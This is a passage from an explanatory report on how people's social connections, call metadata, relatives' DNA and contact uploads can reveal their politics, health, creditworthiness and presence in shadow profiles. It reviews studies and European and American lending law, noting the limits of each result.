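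According to Hinds and Joinson, the ground truth for these results came from users who declared their political affiliation, and such people are probably more political than average. Their accounts may also be easier to classify than those of users who keep their views to themselves.

Barberá, whose work Hinds and Joinson also describe, used only whom people follow, not what they write. His model placed each user on a continuous scale from left to right instead of sorting them into two parties. He applied it in the United States and several European countries, and other political scientists have since adopted the method. The estimates correlated strongly with voting records, which is probably the best evidence that ties alone can reveal political views, because it checks the estimates against something other than a profile. Still, following a politician is close to a political statement,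 so the result doesn't show how much ordinary friends would reveal.

A more recent study grouped 475 members of the US Congress by whom they interacted with on Twitter. PsyPost's *Can an algorithm predict a politician's future just by analyzing their tweets?* reports that 463 of them, or 97%, behaved like the others in their own community. Some of the 12 exceptions were House members who interacted as senators do, and two of these, Peter Welch and Andy Kim, later won Senate seats. Politicians are among the easiest people to classify, because their job involves talking to allies in public and their party is already known, so the 97% figure doesn't show how accurate such methods would be for private citizens.

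### What friends add to a person's own posts

How well friendships reveal political views depends on the kind of tie. In the Twitter study by Al Zamal and colleagues, a person's neighbours in the network provided information that the person's own account didn't contain. Among the college students, adding data about friends to data about favourites raised accuracy from 45.2% to 57.8%, but guessing "liberal" for everyone was right almost as often. Gong and Liu found that Google+ users' friends were a better clue than their app reviews, but for cities, employers and fields of study rather than political views.

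Friends are likely to be most informative about people who post little. A text model has almost no data on a user who has written five tweets, but that user may follow 200 accounts that tweet every day. Hinds and Joinson suggest more generally that network data may improve predictions about people whose own data is sparse or distorted. Yet of the 25 social media studies on political orientation in their review, 24 used language and 10 used the network.

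When people do post a lot, their posts already contain part of what their friends reveal. A study of gender in the same review found that men whose writing a model misclassified as women's also tended to have more women in their networks, possibly because people adapt their language to those around them. If the same is true of politics, a model that uses someone's posts already captures some of their friends' influence, so adding data about the friends will help less than the accuracy of predictions from friends alone suggests.

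A person's posts don't reveal their politics very precisely either. Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues asked Twitter users to place themselves on a seven-point scale from very conservative to very liberal, then tried to predict their answers from their language. Hinds and Joinson report that the predictions were right 22% to 27% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing. Much higher accuracy figures generally come from the easier task of telling two parties apart.

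No study in the review combined data on friends with data on a person's own behaviour to infer sexual orientation, so the two can only be compared across different groups of people. According to *Facebook ‘Likes’ Can Be Used to Correctly Predict if You're Gay* (Towle, 2013), the 2013 study of Facebook Likes distinguished gay from straight men with an AUC of 0.88, lesbian from straight women with an AUC of 0.75, and Democrats from Republicans with an AUC of 0.85. Studies that used other people's data had an AUC of around 0.80. Likes may therefore be somewhat more revealing than friends, though the samples are too different to be sure. The lower figure for women suggests that the gap in accuracy between men and women isn't limited to predictions based on friendships.

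These comparisons are difficult to update because researchers have used so many different models and kinds of data. *Party Prediction for Twitter* (Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues, 2023) surveyed and directly compared models that predict a user's party. It found that the choice of model seemed arbitrary in much of the literature, even though a model's accuracy can significantly change the conclusions of research that relies on it.

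Their survey is also evidence that people's politics are inferred in practice. Many academic studies compare how supporters of different parties behave on social media, usually after a model has assigned each user to a party. The users need not have told anyone how they vote. Evidence of commercial or political use is less clear. The best-known case is Cambridge Analytica, a data analytics company that used data from about 87 million Facebook accounts without explicit consent. Hinds and Joinson write that the company "supposedly" used the data to target adverts in the 2016 American presidential election and the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union. Even if it did, that would not show that it inferred anyone's politics from their friends.

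## What can connections reveal about health?

A person's connections can reveal health conditions through medical contacts, infection and inheritance. Someone with a heart condition calls a cardiologist, someone with an infection may have caught it from a partner, and someone with an inherited disease has relatives who may carry the same gene. The evidence is strongest for relatives, because the rules of inheritance determine the odds that they share a gene. It is weakest for friends, because friends often share political views but few people choose their friends by heart rhythm or genes.

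### Whom a person calls

A call to a cardiologist can suggest that the caller has a heart problem, even if the cardiologist's own heart is healthy. This kind of inference depends on the contact's identity and doesn't require homophily. Phone companies record the numbers, times and lengths of calls, known as metadata, even when nobody listens to the calls.

Jonathan Mayer, Patrick Mutchler and John Mitchell of Stanford University tested how much these records reveal. Volunteers installed MetaPhone, an Android app that sent the researchers their call and text logs. *The secret things you give away through your phone metadata* (Akpan, 2016) reports that 823 adults took part over eight months, and that their logs contained 251,788 calls, 1,234,231 texts and 62,229 different phone numbers.

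The researchers first had to find out who the numbers belonged to. They searched for 30,000 randomly chosen numbers on Facebook, Yelp and Google Places and identified 32% of them. Adding 70 minutes of Google searches and a $19.95 public records service raised the figure to 82%. Seventy minutes is too short to search for thousands of numbers, so the 82% probably comes from a much smaller sample. It still suggests that anyone willing to spend a little time and money can identify most numbers.

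An interim report on 546 volunteers, Mutchler (2014), in *MetaPhone the sensitivity of telephone metadata*, gives the share who had at least one call with each kind of organization. (Akpan describes the 57% in the first row as a share of calls, but it is a share of people.)

| Kind of number | Volunteers with at least one call |
|---|---|
| Any health service | 57% |
| Pharmacy | 30% |
| Mental health and family services | 8% |
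| Sexual and reproductive health | 6% |
| Cardiology | 2% |
| Oncology | 1% |
| Substance abuse | 1% |

More than half the volunteers had called a health service, so that alone hardly distinguishes one person from another. A call to a cancer clinic is more informative, but the caller may be a patient's daughter or someone applying for a job there. The strongest inferences came from combinations of calls. One volunteer spoke at length with cardiologists, talked briefly with a medical laboratory, received calls from a pharmacy and called a reporting hotline for a device that monitors irregular heartbeats. Another had been in touch with neurology practices, a specialty pharmacy and the hotline for a drug prescribed only for relapsing multiple sclerosis. A third had a long early-morning call with her sister, called the local Planned Parenthood clinic several times two days later, and called it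 again over the following month. That pattern suggests a pregnancy, but the clinics also provide contraception and cancer screening.

The researchers corroborated only one of these three inferences, the arrhythmia, using public sources. They decided not to contact the other two volunteers because the matters were so sensitive. A few striking cases can't give an accuracy rate, and the only rate Mutchler reports for an inference of this kind is for religion. Fifteen volunteers had stated their religious position on Facebook and had also called a religious organization. Guessing that each volunteer belonged to the religion whose organizations they called most was correct for 11 of the 15, or 73%, but with so few people the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 89%.

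Phone records also expose people only indirectly connected to a suspect. When the US National Security Agency (NSA) examined a suspect's records, its analysts could also look at anyone within two calls of that person. Stanford News' *Stanford computer scientists show telephone metadata can reveal surprisingly sensitive personal information* (2016) reports a Stanford team's estimate that this rule could reach about 25,000 people from a single phone. The NSA ended its bulk collection around the end of 2015, though it could still obtain individual suspects' records through a special court. The Stanford team tested what an analyst could learn from such records but did not examine whether any analyst had used them to infer someone's health.

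### What friends' health adds

For most illnesses, having a friend with the condition is a much weaker clue than calling a specialist. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10% of people have had depression, and that the rate is 15% among friends of people who have had it and therefore about 9.4% among everyone else's friends. If two of a person's ten friends have had depression and eight have not, Bayes' rule raises the estimate for that person from 10% to about 14%. Even with four friends out of ten, the estimate is only about 33%. The program would also need the friends' medical histories, which people seldom put on a profile.

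The few health studies in Hinds and Joinson's review can't replace these invented figures. The review covers digital traces of every kind, so it doesn't establish how much a prediction based on a person's own data improves when information about their friends is added.

Infections are different because they can spread through the tie itself. One infected sexual partner matters far more than ten infected acquaintances, so a model needs data on which ties carry risk. A Facebook friend list doesn't distinguish a partner from a cousin or a former classmate, but phone records do this better. Akpan reports that the Stanford team identified volunteers' romantic partners with 80% accuracy from the volume of calls and 76% from the number of texts, checked against Facebook relationship statuses. Health departments get this information more directly by asking patients to name their partners.

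### Friend lists in HIV prevention

Friend lists can also help health workers without predicting who is ill. Khanna, Goodreau and colleagues (2018), in *Using Partially-Observed Facebook Networks to Develop a Peer-Based HIV Prevention Intervention*, wanted to increase the use of pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), medication that reduces the risk of HIV infection by more than 90% when taken as prescribed. They worked with young Black men in Chicago who have sex with men. This group has high rates of HIV, and advice aimed at individuals had had limited success. They planned to recruit about 300 well-connected people and train them to spread information about PrEP.

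The wider project had recruited 618 men aged 16 to 29, of whom 490 had a Facebook profile. Of these, 322 agreed to share their Facebook data, but 24 could not log in, leaving 298. Their friend lists included 182,998 people who took no part in the study, about 614 per participant.

The researchers kept the 587 outsiders who were friends with at least 30 of the participants, and looked at the age, gender and city on their profiles. They could not see which outsiders were friends with one another, so they used a statistical model to fill in those friendships. The model assumed that outsiders with more friends among the participants would also have more friends among the other outsiders. They generated 100 versions of the network and looked for the people best placed to spread information in each one.

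One method, eigenvector centrality, gives people high scores if their friends also have high scores. It selected 301 people in at least half of the versions, including 232 outsiders. It would also have selected 183 of those outsiders from the recorded friendships alone. A second method looked for a set of people who could together reach the whole network through short chains of friends. It selected 202 outsiders, but would have selected only 66 of them without the guessed friendships. The researchers preferred eigenvector centrality because its choices were more stable, but they could not tell which method made better choices.

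The potential benefit is considerable, since messages from trusted friends may reach men whom clinics don't. But Khanna and colleagues selected candidates for a later programme and did not measure whether anyone started taking PrEP or avoided infection. They also acknowledge that earlier peer-based HIV programmes had limited effect in some populations.

The 298 participants consented to share their friend lists, but the article does not mention seeking consent from the 587 outsiders whose profiles the researchers analysed. Being friends with 30 men from a study of men who have sex with men is a clue to a person's own sexual orientation. Khanna and colleagues did not draw that inference, and the outsiders did not need to belong to the group to be useful to the study. But anyone else who obtained the list could draw the inference using only data that other people had agreed to share.

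It might have been practical to ask the 587 people who mattered for permission, but the researchers had to process the full lists to identify them. Asking all 182,998 people first would have been impractical. Even the 168 men who had a Facebook profile but did not agree to share their data could still appear in the lists of friends who did.

### What a relative's DNA reveals

People can change their friend lists, but they can't change who their biological siblings are. Full siblings inherit their DNA from the same two parents, so a genetic test of one sibling changes the probability that the other carries a particular gene variant. In *My sister's keeper?*, Cassa, Schmidt and colleagues (2008) calculated the size of this change using only one sibling's result and the frequency of each variant in the population.

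A recessive condition affects people only if they inherit a faulty copy of a gene from each parent. People with one faulty copy are healthy carriers. Suppose 1% of the gene's copies in a population are faulty, so about one person in 10,000 has the condition. A man has it, and his sister has never been tested.

For this gene, there is a one-in-four chance that the sister inherited the same two copies as her brother, in which case she has the condition too. There is a one-in-two chance that she inherited one of the same copies. She then has one faulty copy for certain, and a 1% chance that the other is faulty. In the remaining quarter of cases she shares neither copy with him, and her odds are the same as anyone else's. Her probability of having the condition is therefore:

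$$\frac14\times 1+\frac12\times 0.01+\frac14\times 0.01^2\approx 0.255$$

| Sister's faulty copies | Before her brother's result | After her brother's result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.01% | 24.5% |
| One (carrier) | 1.98% | 50.0% |
| Two (has the condition) | 0.01% | 25.5% |

Her brother's result raises her chance of being a carrier about 25-fold and her chance of having the condition more than 2,500-fold. If the condition always appears in childhood and she is a healthy adult, the last row no longer applies, and her chance of being a carrier rises to 67%. The result also makes it nearly certain that both of their parents carry at least one faulty copy, though neither has been tested.

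Relatives' genetic test results sometimes leave almost no doubt about a person's own. One faulty copy of a gene is enough to cause Huntington's disease, so each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it. If a man's father has the disease and the man's daughter tests positive, he almost certainly carries the faulty copy too. He may have chosen not to find out, as many people at risk do.

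For many other conditions, a variant raises the risk of illness without making it certain. Cassa and colleagues estimate this risk by multiplying the probability that a person has the variant by the probability that someone with it becomes ill. If a sibling's result implies a 50% chance that a person has a variant, and 40% of people with that variant become ill, the person's risk from it is 20%. Their total risk is higher because people without the variant can also become ill.

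Cassa and colleagues also tested their method on genetic data from 30 families of two parents and one child, using the child's DNA to guess the DNA of a hypothetical sibling. Where the child had two copies of the common variant and the rare variant made up less than 5% of copies, the guesses were 98.5% accurate. This is less impressive than it seems, because most people have two common copies at such places anyway. If 2% of copies are rare, guessing "two common copies" for everybody is right 96% of the time. Where the child had one copy of each variant and the rare one made up more than 20% of copies, accuracy was 57.7%. The researchers had no real siblings to test, so they counted a guess as correct when it matched the most likely result given the parents' DNA.

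An insurer could use these probabilities without testing the person. Cassa and colleagues noted that the 2008 US law against genetic discrimination would not prevent insurers from using genetic tests to set premiums for life, disability and long-term care insurance.

### Finding a person through a distant cousin

The information that relatives provide about health fades quickly with distance. Becerra-Loaiza, González-Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *Single Nucleotide Polymorphisms in Distant Kinship Inference and Forensic Genetic Genealogy*, give the formula for the expected share of DNA that two relatives have inherited from the same ancestors:

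$$r=\sum\left(\frac12\right)^{k}$$

Here $k$ is the number of parent-to-child steps along a path between the two people, and the sum covers every such path. Third cousins share a pair of great-great-grandparents, which gives two paths of eight steps each, so $r$ is 1/128, or about 0.8%. It is 12.5% for first cousins and 50% for full siblings. If a third cousin carries a rare variant, the chance that a person inherited the same copy is therefore less than 1%.

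In theory, a DNA match with a third cousin is enough to identify someone. Genealogy databases compare hundreds of thousands of points in two people's DNA and look for long stretches that both inherited from the same ancestor. A few such stretches can suggest a family connection, even though they make up a tiny part of the genome. In *Identity inference of genomic data using long-range familial searches*, Erlich, Shor and colleagues (2018) used data on 1.28 million customers of DNA testing services to project that about 60% of searches for people of European descent would find a third cousin or closer relative.

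This matters for health because a DNA sample can contain information about disease risk. If a cousin's profile helps someone identify the person who gave an anonymous research sample, any health information in the sample can be linked to that person. The 60% reported by Erlich and colleagues is only the chance of finding a relative, not the chance of identifying the person or predicting their health.

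Police now use the method routinely enough to establish its practical value. Investigators upload a profile made from crime-scene DNA to a database such as GEDmatch or FamilyTreeDNA and receive a list of possible relatives. Genealogists then build family trees from public records and narrow the candidates by age, sex and location. A laboratory then compares the crime-scene DNA with a sample from the suspect. Becerra-Loaiza and colleagues stress that a database match is only a lead until this last step confirms it.

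The method became widely known in 2018, when it led police to the Golden State Killer in California. It has also helped clear a man wrongly convicted of the 1996 murder of Angie Dodge in Idaho. In 2026 a Bronx jury convicted a man of a rape committed more than 20 years earlier, after police found a distant relative's profile on a genealogy site. Prosecutors called it the first such conviction by a New York jury in a sexual assault cold case (Max, 2026, *A Bronx rape went unsolved for 20 years*). Investigators also use the method to identify the dead, and CP24's *She was 'Chelsea Jane Doe' for nearly 26 years* (2026) attributes one such identification partly to the growing number of people who upload their DNA.

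Becerra-Loaiza and colleagues report that most users of the databases are Americans of European ancestry, so searches are less likely to succeed for people from other backgrounds. In communities where people have often married within the group, members share more DNA than their family trees would suggest and can look more closely related than they are. People who have never taken a test can still be found through relatives who have, and they have no profile to delete.

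## Do lenders judge people by their contacts, and does it predict repayment?

Creditworthiness, the likelihood that a person will repay a loan, is easier to check than a political view because the lender eventually learns whether the borrower repaid. Researchers can therefore test predictions based on a person's contacts against repayment records. These tests cover only people who received a loan, since nobody knows whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

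### From contacts to a credit score

A conventional credit score uses the applicant's own financial record. According to Wei, Yildirim and colleagues (2016), in *Credit Scoring with Social Network Data*, debt level, length of credit history and on-time payment make up about 80% of the FICO score, the best-known American credit score. To use the applicant's contacts as well, a lender needs a graph that includes people whose repayment records it knows, such as a bank's own customers. The ties can be phone calls or friendships on a website. Yang and Vasistha (2026), in *Relational Graph Modeling for Credit Default Prediction*, also mention shared employers, addresses and devices.

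The lender then turns the graph into numbers that enter the scoring formula beside income and age. The simplest is a count of the applicant's contacts who are behind on payments. An exposure score also takes account of more distant people, much as label propagation does:

$$\xi_{k+1}=\alpha W\xi_k+(1-\alpha)z$$

Here $\xi_k$ lists everyone's exposure scores after round $k$, $W$ holds the strength of the tie between each pair of people, and $z$ marks people known to have missed payments. If $\alpha$ is 0.85, each person's new score comes 85% from their contacts' scores and 15% from their own entry in $z$. The method, personalized PageRank, adapts the algorithm Google used to rank web pages.

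### Friends who put money in

Prosper.com, an American website that opened in 2006, let individuals bid to fund each other's loans. Borrowers could list their friends on the site. Lin, Prabhala and Viswanathan (2013), in *Judging Borrowers by the Company They Keep*, found that borrowers with friendships on the site were more likely to be funded, paid lower interest rates and defaulted less often. An earlier version of the study, *Social Networks as Signaling Mechanisms* (2009), covers 205,132 loan requests from January 2007 to May 2008, of which 16,500 were funded.

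The researchers estimated how default rates varied with the kinds of friends a borrower had, after adjusting for credit grade, card use and debt relative to income. They counted a loan as in default if a payment was at least two months late. The number of friends did not predict default. Having a friend registered as a lender on the site was associated with a 9% lower default rate, having a lender friend who bid on the loan with a 14% lower rate, and having one whose bid succeeded with a 21% lower rate. If 20% of comparable borrowers defaulted, about 16% of borrowers with a successful bid from a friend would.

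Lin and colleagues think friends' bids more likely revealed what they already knew about the borrower than put pressure on the borrower to repay, because friends' median contribution was less than 1% of the loan. A bid is closer to a personal reference than to an inference from a friend list. Borrowers whose friends had registered as lenders but had never lent, and did not bid on the loan, were less likely to get funding, and those who got it paid about 0.2 percentage points more interest.

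One result does resemble the neighbour vote, in that borrowers with more defaults among their friends were more likely to default themselves. But the study doesn't measure how much this would improve a lender's ranking of borrowers. Friendships on such a site are also easy to make for show.

### Call records

*The Value of Big Data for Credit Scoring* (Óskarsdóttir, Bravo and colleagues, 2020) did measure the gain. The researchers linked five months of call records, covering almost 90 million phone numbers, to the accounts of more than two million customers of a bank in the same country. They studied 22,000 people who had received a credit card during three months of 2015. About 4.5% defaulted, meaning they made at least three late payments in the following year. The researchers trained random forests on 70% of these people and tested the models on the rest.

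| Data in the model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Bank data (age, marital status, residence, spending) | 0.899 |
| The person's own calling pattern | 0.870 |
| Late payments among direct contacts | 0.770 |
| Exposure scores from personalized PageRank | 0.834 |
| Bank data and calling pattern | 0.923 |
| All phone data, without bank data | 0.915 |
| Everything | 0.922 |

Contacts' late payments predicted default fairly well on their own, but they added nothing once the model had the bank data and the person's calling pattern, meaning the number, length and timing of the calls they made and received. That pattern, which doesn't depend on whether the contacts pay their debts, accounted for the whole gain of 0.023 over bank data.

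One reason may be that defaulters hardly clustered. They had 13% fewer ties to one another than random mixing would produce and 19% fewer ties to non-defaulters, so they had fewer contacts than other people. By these figures, a defaulter's contact was about 1.3 times as likely to be a defaulter as a non-defaulter's contact was. Learning that one of an applicant's contacts had defaulted would therefore raise the applicant's estimated chance of default from 4.5% to about 6%.

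Logistic regression, the industry's standard method, reached an AUC of only 0.587 on the same bank data and 0.612 on all the data. Óskarsdóttir and colleagues attribute the gap to patterns that a simple formula can't capture, but they write that newer methods have usually brought only marginal gains in credit scoring. A jump from 0.59 to 0.90 is therefore surprising and needs replication. The study also had no credit bureau scores, so a lender that buys those scores might gain less than 0.023. Everyone in the test already had a bank account and an approved card, so the result is weak evidence about people without a financial record.

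*Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment* (Björkegren and Grissen, 2017) is a better test for people with little or no credit history. It matched call records to repayments on credit from a South American phone company. Among customers with thin financial histories, its method beat models that used credit bureau data, and it did about as well for customers with no history. The fifth of customers it rated riskiest were 2.8 times as likely to default as the fifth it rated safest. These predictions are based on how people use their own phones.

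Óskarsdóttir and colleagues describe a study of microfinance borrowers in which De Cnudde and colleagues used Facebook data. They found that friends who interacted were more informative about repayment than friends who did not, but that people who merely behaved like the borrower were more informative than either.

### Graph neural networks

Graph neural networks can learn which connections matter for a prediction. Yang and Vasistha tested them on 307,511 loan applications, about 8% of which ended in default. Alone, the networks predicted default little better than boosted trees, a strong conventional method that builds many decision trees in sequence. The best results came from adding the networks' output to the conventional data. But their graph of about 31 million nodes links borrowers to their own past loans, instalments and card balances, not to other people, so the study doesn't test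 whether a person's contacts predict repayment.

*Financial Default Prediction via Motif-preserving Graph Neural Network with Curriculum Learning* (2024) uses a graph of borrowers' social ties. For both consumer credit and cash loans, it compares the default rate among defaulters' neighbours in the graph with the rate among other people's neighbours. The difference was larger when the researchers built the graph from motifs, which are small patterns such as three people who all know one another. This makes a tie within a close circle a better clue to default than an isolated tie.

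The clearest recent gain in predicting repayment is for businesses. *DefaultGNN* (2026) presents a model that predicts default from a network of buyers and sellers. Its developers worked with the credit rating agency Techfin Ratings and combined the model's predictions with the agency's existing score. In a simulation of lending decisions, the share of companies approved rose from 51.57% to 58.52%, while the default rate among approved companies stayed at 0.41%. For sole proprietors, approvals rose from 36.13% to 47.24% and the default rate fell from 0.14% to 0.11%. A customer who stops paying can directly push a small supplier into default, which is seldom true of a friend. Still, a sole proprietor is an individual whom this model would judge partly by their customers.

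### Dropping poorer friends

All of these tests use ties that people formed without a lender in mind. Wei and colleagues asked what would happen once borrowers knew that their friends counted. In their model, every person has a hidden level of creditworthiness, and people are more likely to become friends if their levels are close. The lender sees a noisy reading of each person's level and combines the applicant's reading with those of their friends:

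$$\mu_i=\frac{c\,y_i+\frac{c}{c+1}\sum_{j}y_j}{c+\frac{c}{c+1}n_i}$$

Here $\mu_i$ is applicant $i$'s score, $y_i$ is the applicant's reading, the $y_j$ are the readings for the applicant's $n_i$ friends, and $c$ is the precision of a reading, which is higher when the lender's records are better. If $c$ is 1, each friend's reading counts half as much as the applicant's own.

Suppose two applicants have identical records, with an average reading of 0, and four friends each. If one applicant's friends all have readings of 1, that applicant's score is 0.67, which the model converts to a 66% chance of repayment. If the other's friends all have readings of −1, the chance is 34%. Solvent friends could help an applicant with little credit history in the same way.

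An applicant with the same average record has three friends at 1 and one at −1. The score is 0.33, which means a 58% chance of repayment. Dropping the friend at −1 raises the score to 0.60 and the chance to 65%, though the applicant's finances haven't changed and the lender has less information.

If everybody behaves this way, friends become more alike, so each one is a better clue, but people also have fewer friends. Wei and colleagues show that scores become more accurate when $c$ is high enough and less accurate when $c$ is 1 or lower, that is, where individual records are poor and lenders have most reason to want social data. In a version of the model with only good and bad risks, the bad risks avoid one another because a tie between them confirms the lender's suspicion. In the model, the threat of losing friends can also push people to improve their finances. These results are theoretical,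 and the researchers did not observe borrowers dropping friends.

### Which lenders used friends

Prosper provides the best evidence that lenders judge people by their contacts, because its lenders gave better terms to borrowers with certain kinds of friends. Those lenders were individuals investing small sums. Prosper ended its auctions in December 2010 and began setting interest rates itself.

The best-known case of a company scoring borrowers is Lenddo, which operated in Mexico, Colombia and the Philippines. Wei and colleagues write that it reportedly used applicants' education, employment, followers and friends, and information about those friends. Applicants agreed to let Lenddo scan accounts such as Facebook, Gmail and LinkedIn, but they could not consent for their friends. These reports show that Lenddo collected data on friends, but not how much that data affected any decision. In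 2017 Lenddo merged with Entrepreneurial Finance Lab, which scored borrowers with psychometric tests.

By then lenders had less access to data about people's contacts. In 2015 Facebook stopped letting most apps collect information about a user's friends unless those friends used the app too. In 2023 Google barred personal loan apps in its store from reading users' phone contacts.

A well-known Facebook patent describes a lender that averages the credit ratings of an applicant's friends and rejects the application if the average falls below a minimum. The United States granted the patent, which came from Friendster, in August 2015. The lending rule appears in one passage, and the rest is mostly about using social ties to filter messages and search results. A patent doesn't show that anybody uses the idea, and there is no public evidence that Facebook or any lender applied this rule.

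### Credit rules in the European Union

EU law now largely prevents lenders from using people's social networks to decide on consumer loans. *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) requires lenders to check whether consumers can repay, using information about their income, expenses and other financial circumstances. Article 18 excludes special category data, which include health, sexual orientation and political opinions, and adds that social networks do not count as an external source of information. Article 19 also forbids lenders to process social network data that they find in credit databases. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2021) had called for the ban on special category data while the directive was still a proposal.

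The rules apply from 20 November 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Consumer Credit Directive including data protection measures*, and each member state enforces them through its own legislation. It is less clear how far they cover data that don't come from a social media site. To use its internal records of which customers pay each other, a bank would have to argue that a contact's missed payments are information about the applicant's finances, which seems a stretch. The directive doesn't cover loans to businesses, so it would not stop a lender from using a network of buyers and sellers.

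EU law also limits automated credit scoring. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, which had given a lender a low score for a woman who was then refused a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Such decisions are lawful only in limited cases, for example with the person's explicit consent, and the person must be able to contest them. In a February 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how a company used their data to reach a score.

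The new directive also gives consumers a right to human intervention when a lender processes their data automatically. *Automated processing of data in the granting of credits* (Arroyo Amayuelas, 2025) argues that the directive's protections need support from the GDPR and the EU's AI Act. The AI Act bans some forms of "social scoring". According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission's guidelines exempt ordinary credit scoring from the ban unless it leads to disproportionate treatment or relies on unrelated social data.

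### Credit rules in the United States

No federal law in the United States specifically forbids lenders from considering an applicant's friends. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 covers companies that sell lenders information about a person's creditworthiness, character or "mode of living", which is broad enough to include a score based on friends. An applicant can see the file and dispute errors, and a lender that refuses a loan because of such a report must tell the applicant. The right to dispute is of limited use here, because the record of a friend's missed payments may be accurate. The act is a more serious obstacle to the scheme in Facebook's patent, because it lets a lender obtain a person's credit report for a loan that involves that person, and an applicant's friends are not part of the loan.

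The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bars lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and certain other characteristics. American friendships divide sharply by race, so a friend-based score that never uses race could still be lower for applicants from groups with lower incomes, because their friends are more likely to have missed payments. For nearly 50 years, regulators could challenge such a score under the "effects test", also called disparate impact, which covers a policy's results as well as its intent.

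On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that enforces the act, published a rule removing that test from its regulations, effective 21 July. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, says the change breaks with five decades of consistent authority and is part of a wider effort under a 2025 executive order. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) cautions that courts may not accept the agency's reading of the act. Lenders are still barred from deliberate discrimination, including using an applicant's friends as a stand-in for race.

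The rule does not affect disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, or under state law (KPMG, 2026). American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey among the states with strict rules. A friend-based score with racially unequal results is therefore riskier for a lender to use on mortgages than on credit cards, and riskier in those states than in states that rely on federal law.

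## Can a company profile people who never joined its service?

A company can get information about people who never joined its service from people who know them. When a user uploads an address book, for example, the company receives the names and phone numbers of people who have no account. Researchers call whatever the company holds or infers about such a person a full shadow profile.

### How a non-user enters the graph

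Suppose Ruth has never had an account with a particular social network. Her colleague Luis joins and lets the app upload his phone contacts, which include Ruth's name and mobile number. The company checks each number against those of its account holders so that it can suggest friends to Luis. Ruth's number matches none of them. If the company keeps the number instead of deleting it, Ruth becomes a node in its graph with an edge to Luis.

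A month later Ruth's sister Nadia uploads her own address book. She has saved Ruth as "Ruthie", with the same mobile number and an email address. The company can tell from the number that both entries describe one person. It adds an edge between Ruth and Nadia and stores the email address, so it can recognise Ruth in the address book of someone who has only her email. Once several of Ruth's contacts have disclosed a trait, a program can run a neighbour vote for her as it would for a member.

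These edges are weaker evidence than friendships between members because only one side has declared them. Ruth's number may also be in the phone of a plumber who came to her home once.

When Horvát and colleagues wrote in 2012, Facebook asked people opening an account for their email password so that it could read all their contacts. These included people who were not on Facebook, according to infoDOCKET's *New Research* (2012), which carries a Heidelberg University statement on the work. Phones later made uploading contacts easier. More than a billion people had given Facebook's mobile apps permission to read their contact lists, according to *Collective aspects of privacy in the Twitter social network* (Garcia, Goel and colleagues, 2018).

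The chance that a non-user appears in at least one uploaded address book is easy to estimate if everybody decides independently:

$$P=1-(1-a\rho)^{k}$$

Here $a$ is the share of people who have joined, $\rho$ is the share of members who upload their contacts, and $k$ is the number of people who have the non-user in their address books. If 30% of people have joined and half of them upload, someone in ten address books has an 80% chance of appearing in the company's data, and someone in 50 is almost certain to appear. People don't decide independently, since friends tend to join together, so a person whose whole circle stays away is less exposed than the formula suggests.

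The Cambridge Analytica case shows that a few people's choices can expose many others, although it involved people who had accounts. An app collected data about the people who installed it and about their Facebook friends. *Detrimental network effects in privacy* estimates that 270,000 installations would expose 68 million American profiles, close to the 70.6 million that Facebook later reported. By that estimate, about one user in 800 was enough to expose about 32% of American users.

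### Which non-members know each other

Luis's and Nadia's address books connect Ruth to members, but not to friends who also haven't joined. Horvát and colleagues tested whether a company could work out those missing ties. They had no access to real contact uploads, so they simulated them with the Facebook friendships of students at five American universities: Caltech, Georgetown, Oklahoma, Princeton and the University of North Carolina (UNC). They treated each university as a complete society, labelled some students as members and the rest as non-members, and hid every friendship between two non-members. They then used a random forest to try to recover the hidden friendships.

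The researchers varied the share of students who were members and the share of members who uploaded their contacts. They also tried five rules for how membership spreads. Under one rule, all the first member's friends join, then all of their friends, and so on. Under another, each person decides independently whether to join.

For each pair of non-members with at least one member friend in common, the program counted those shared friends, measured how closely connected they were, and counted the three-step paths between the pair. It used no other information, such as age or interests. The researchers trained it on four universities and tested it on the fifth. A real company couldn't see ties between non-members either, but it could train a model in much the same way by pretending that some of its own members had never joined.

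*You are who knows you*, a short version of the research by Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues, reports an AUC above 0.85 at four of the universities when at least half the students were members and at least 40% of members uploaded their contacts. This held for every membership rule except the one in which all of a member's friends join at once. The exception among the universities was Caltech, which had by far the smallest and densest network, and a program trained on that network did worst when tested on the others.

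The AUC makes the task look easier than it is, because most pairs of non-members don't know each other. At four of the universities, there were between 2 and 300 true ties for every 10,000 pairs without one, depending on the settings. So the researchers also counted the true ties, selected the same number of top-ranked pairs, and checked how many were correct. At three universities, at least 40% of the selected pairs were true ties under most of the membership rules.

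Suppose 300 of 10,300 pairs know each other, which is the most favourable ratio. The program picks 300 pairs and gets 120 right, while picking at random would get about nine. The other 180 picks are pairs who don't know each other, and the program misses 180 real ties. A company that added all 300 picks to its graph would therefore add more false ties than true ones, and any trait it inferred through them would be less reliable.

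The simulation also assumes that non-members' friendships look like members' and that email contacts look like Facebook friendships. Horvát and colleagues cite two surveys of university students in which Facebook users and non-users differed in age, ethnicity and gender but not in social trust or life satisfaction. Neither survey measured sociability, which matters more here. A company, however, would know members' ages and locations and might see how often they exchanged messages, and the researchers expect such details to improve the predictions.

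### Sexual orientation outside Friendster

In their Friendster work, Sarigol and colleagues also tried to predict the sexual orientation of people outside the network. Friendster numbered its accounts in the order people joined, so they could identify, say, the first 60% of users to join. They treated the later joiners as non-users and tried to predict what those people would eventually write on their profiles.

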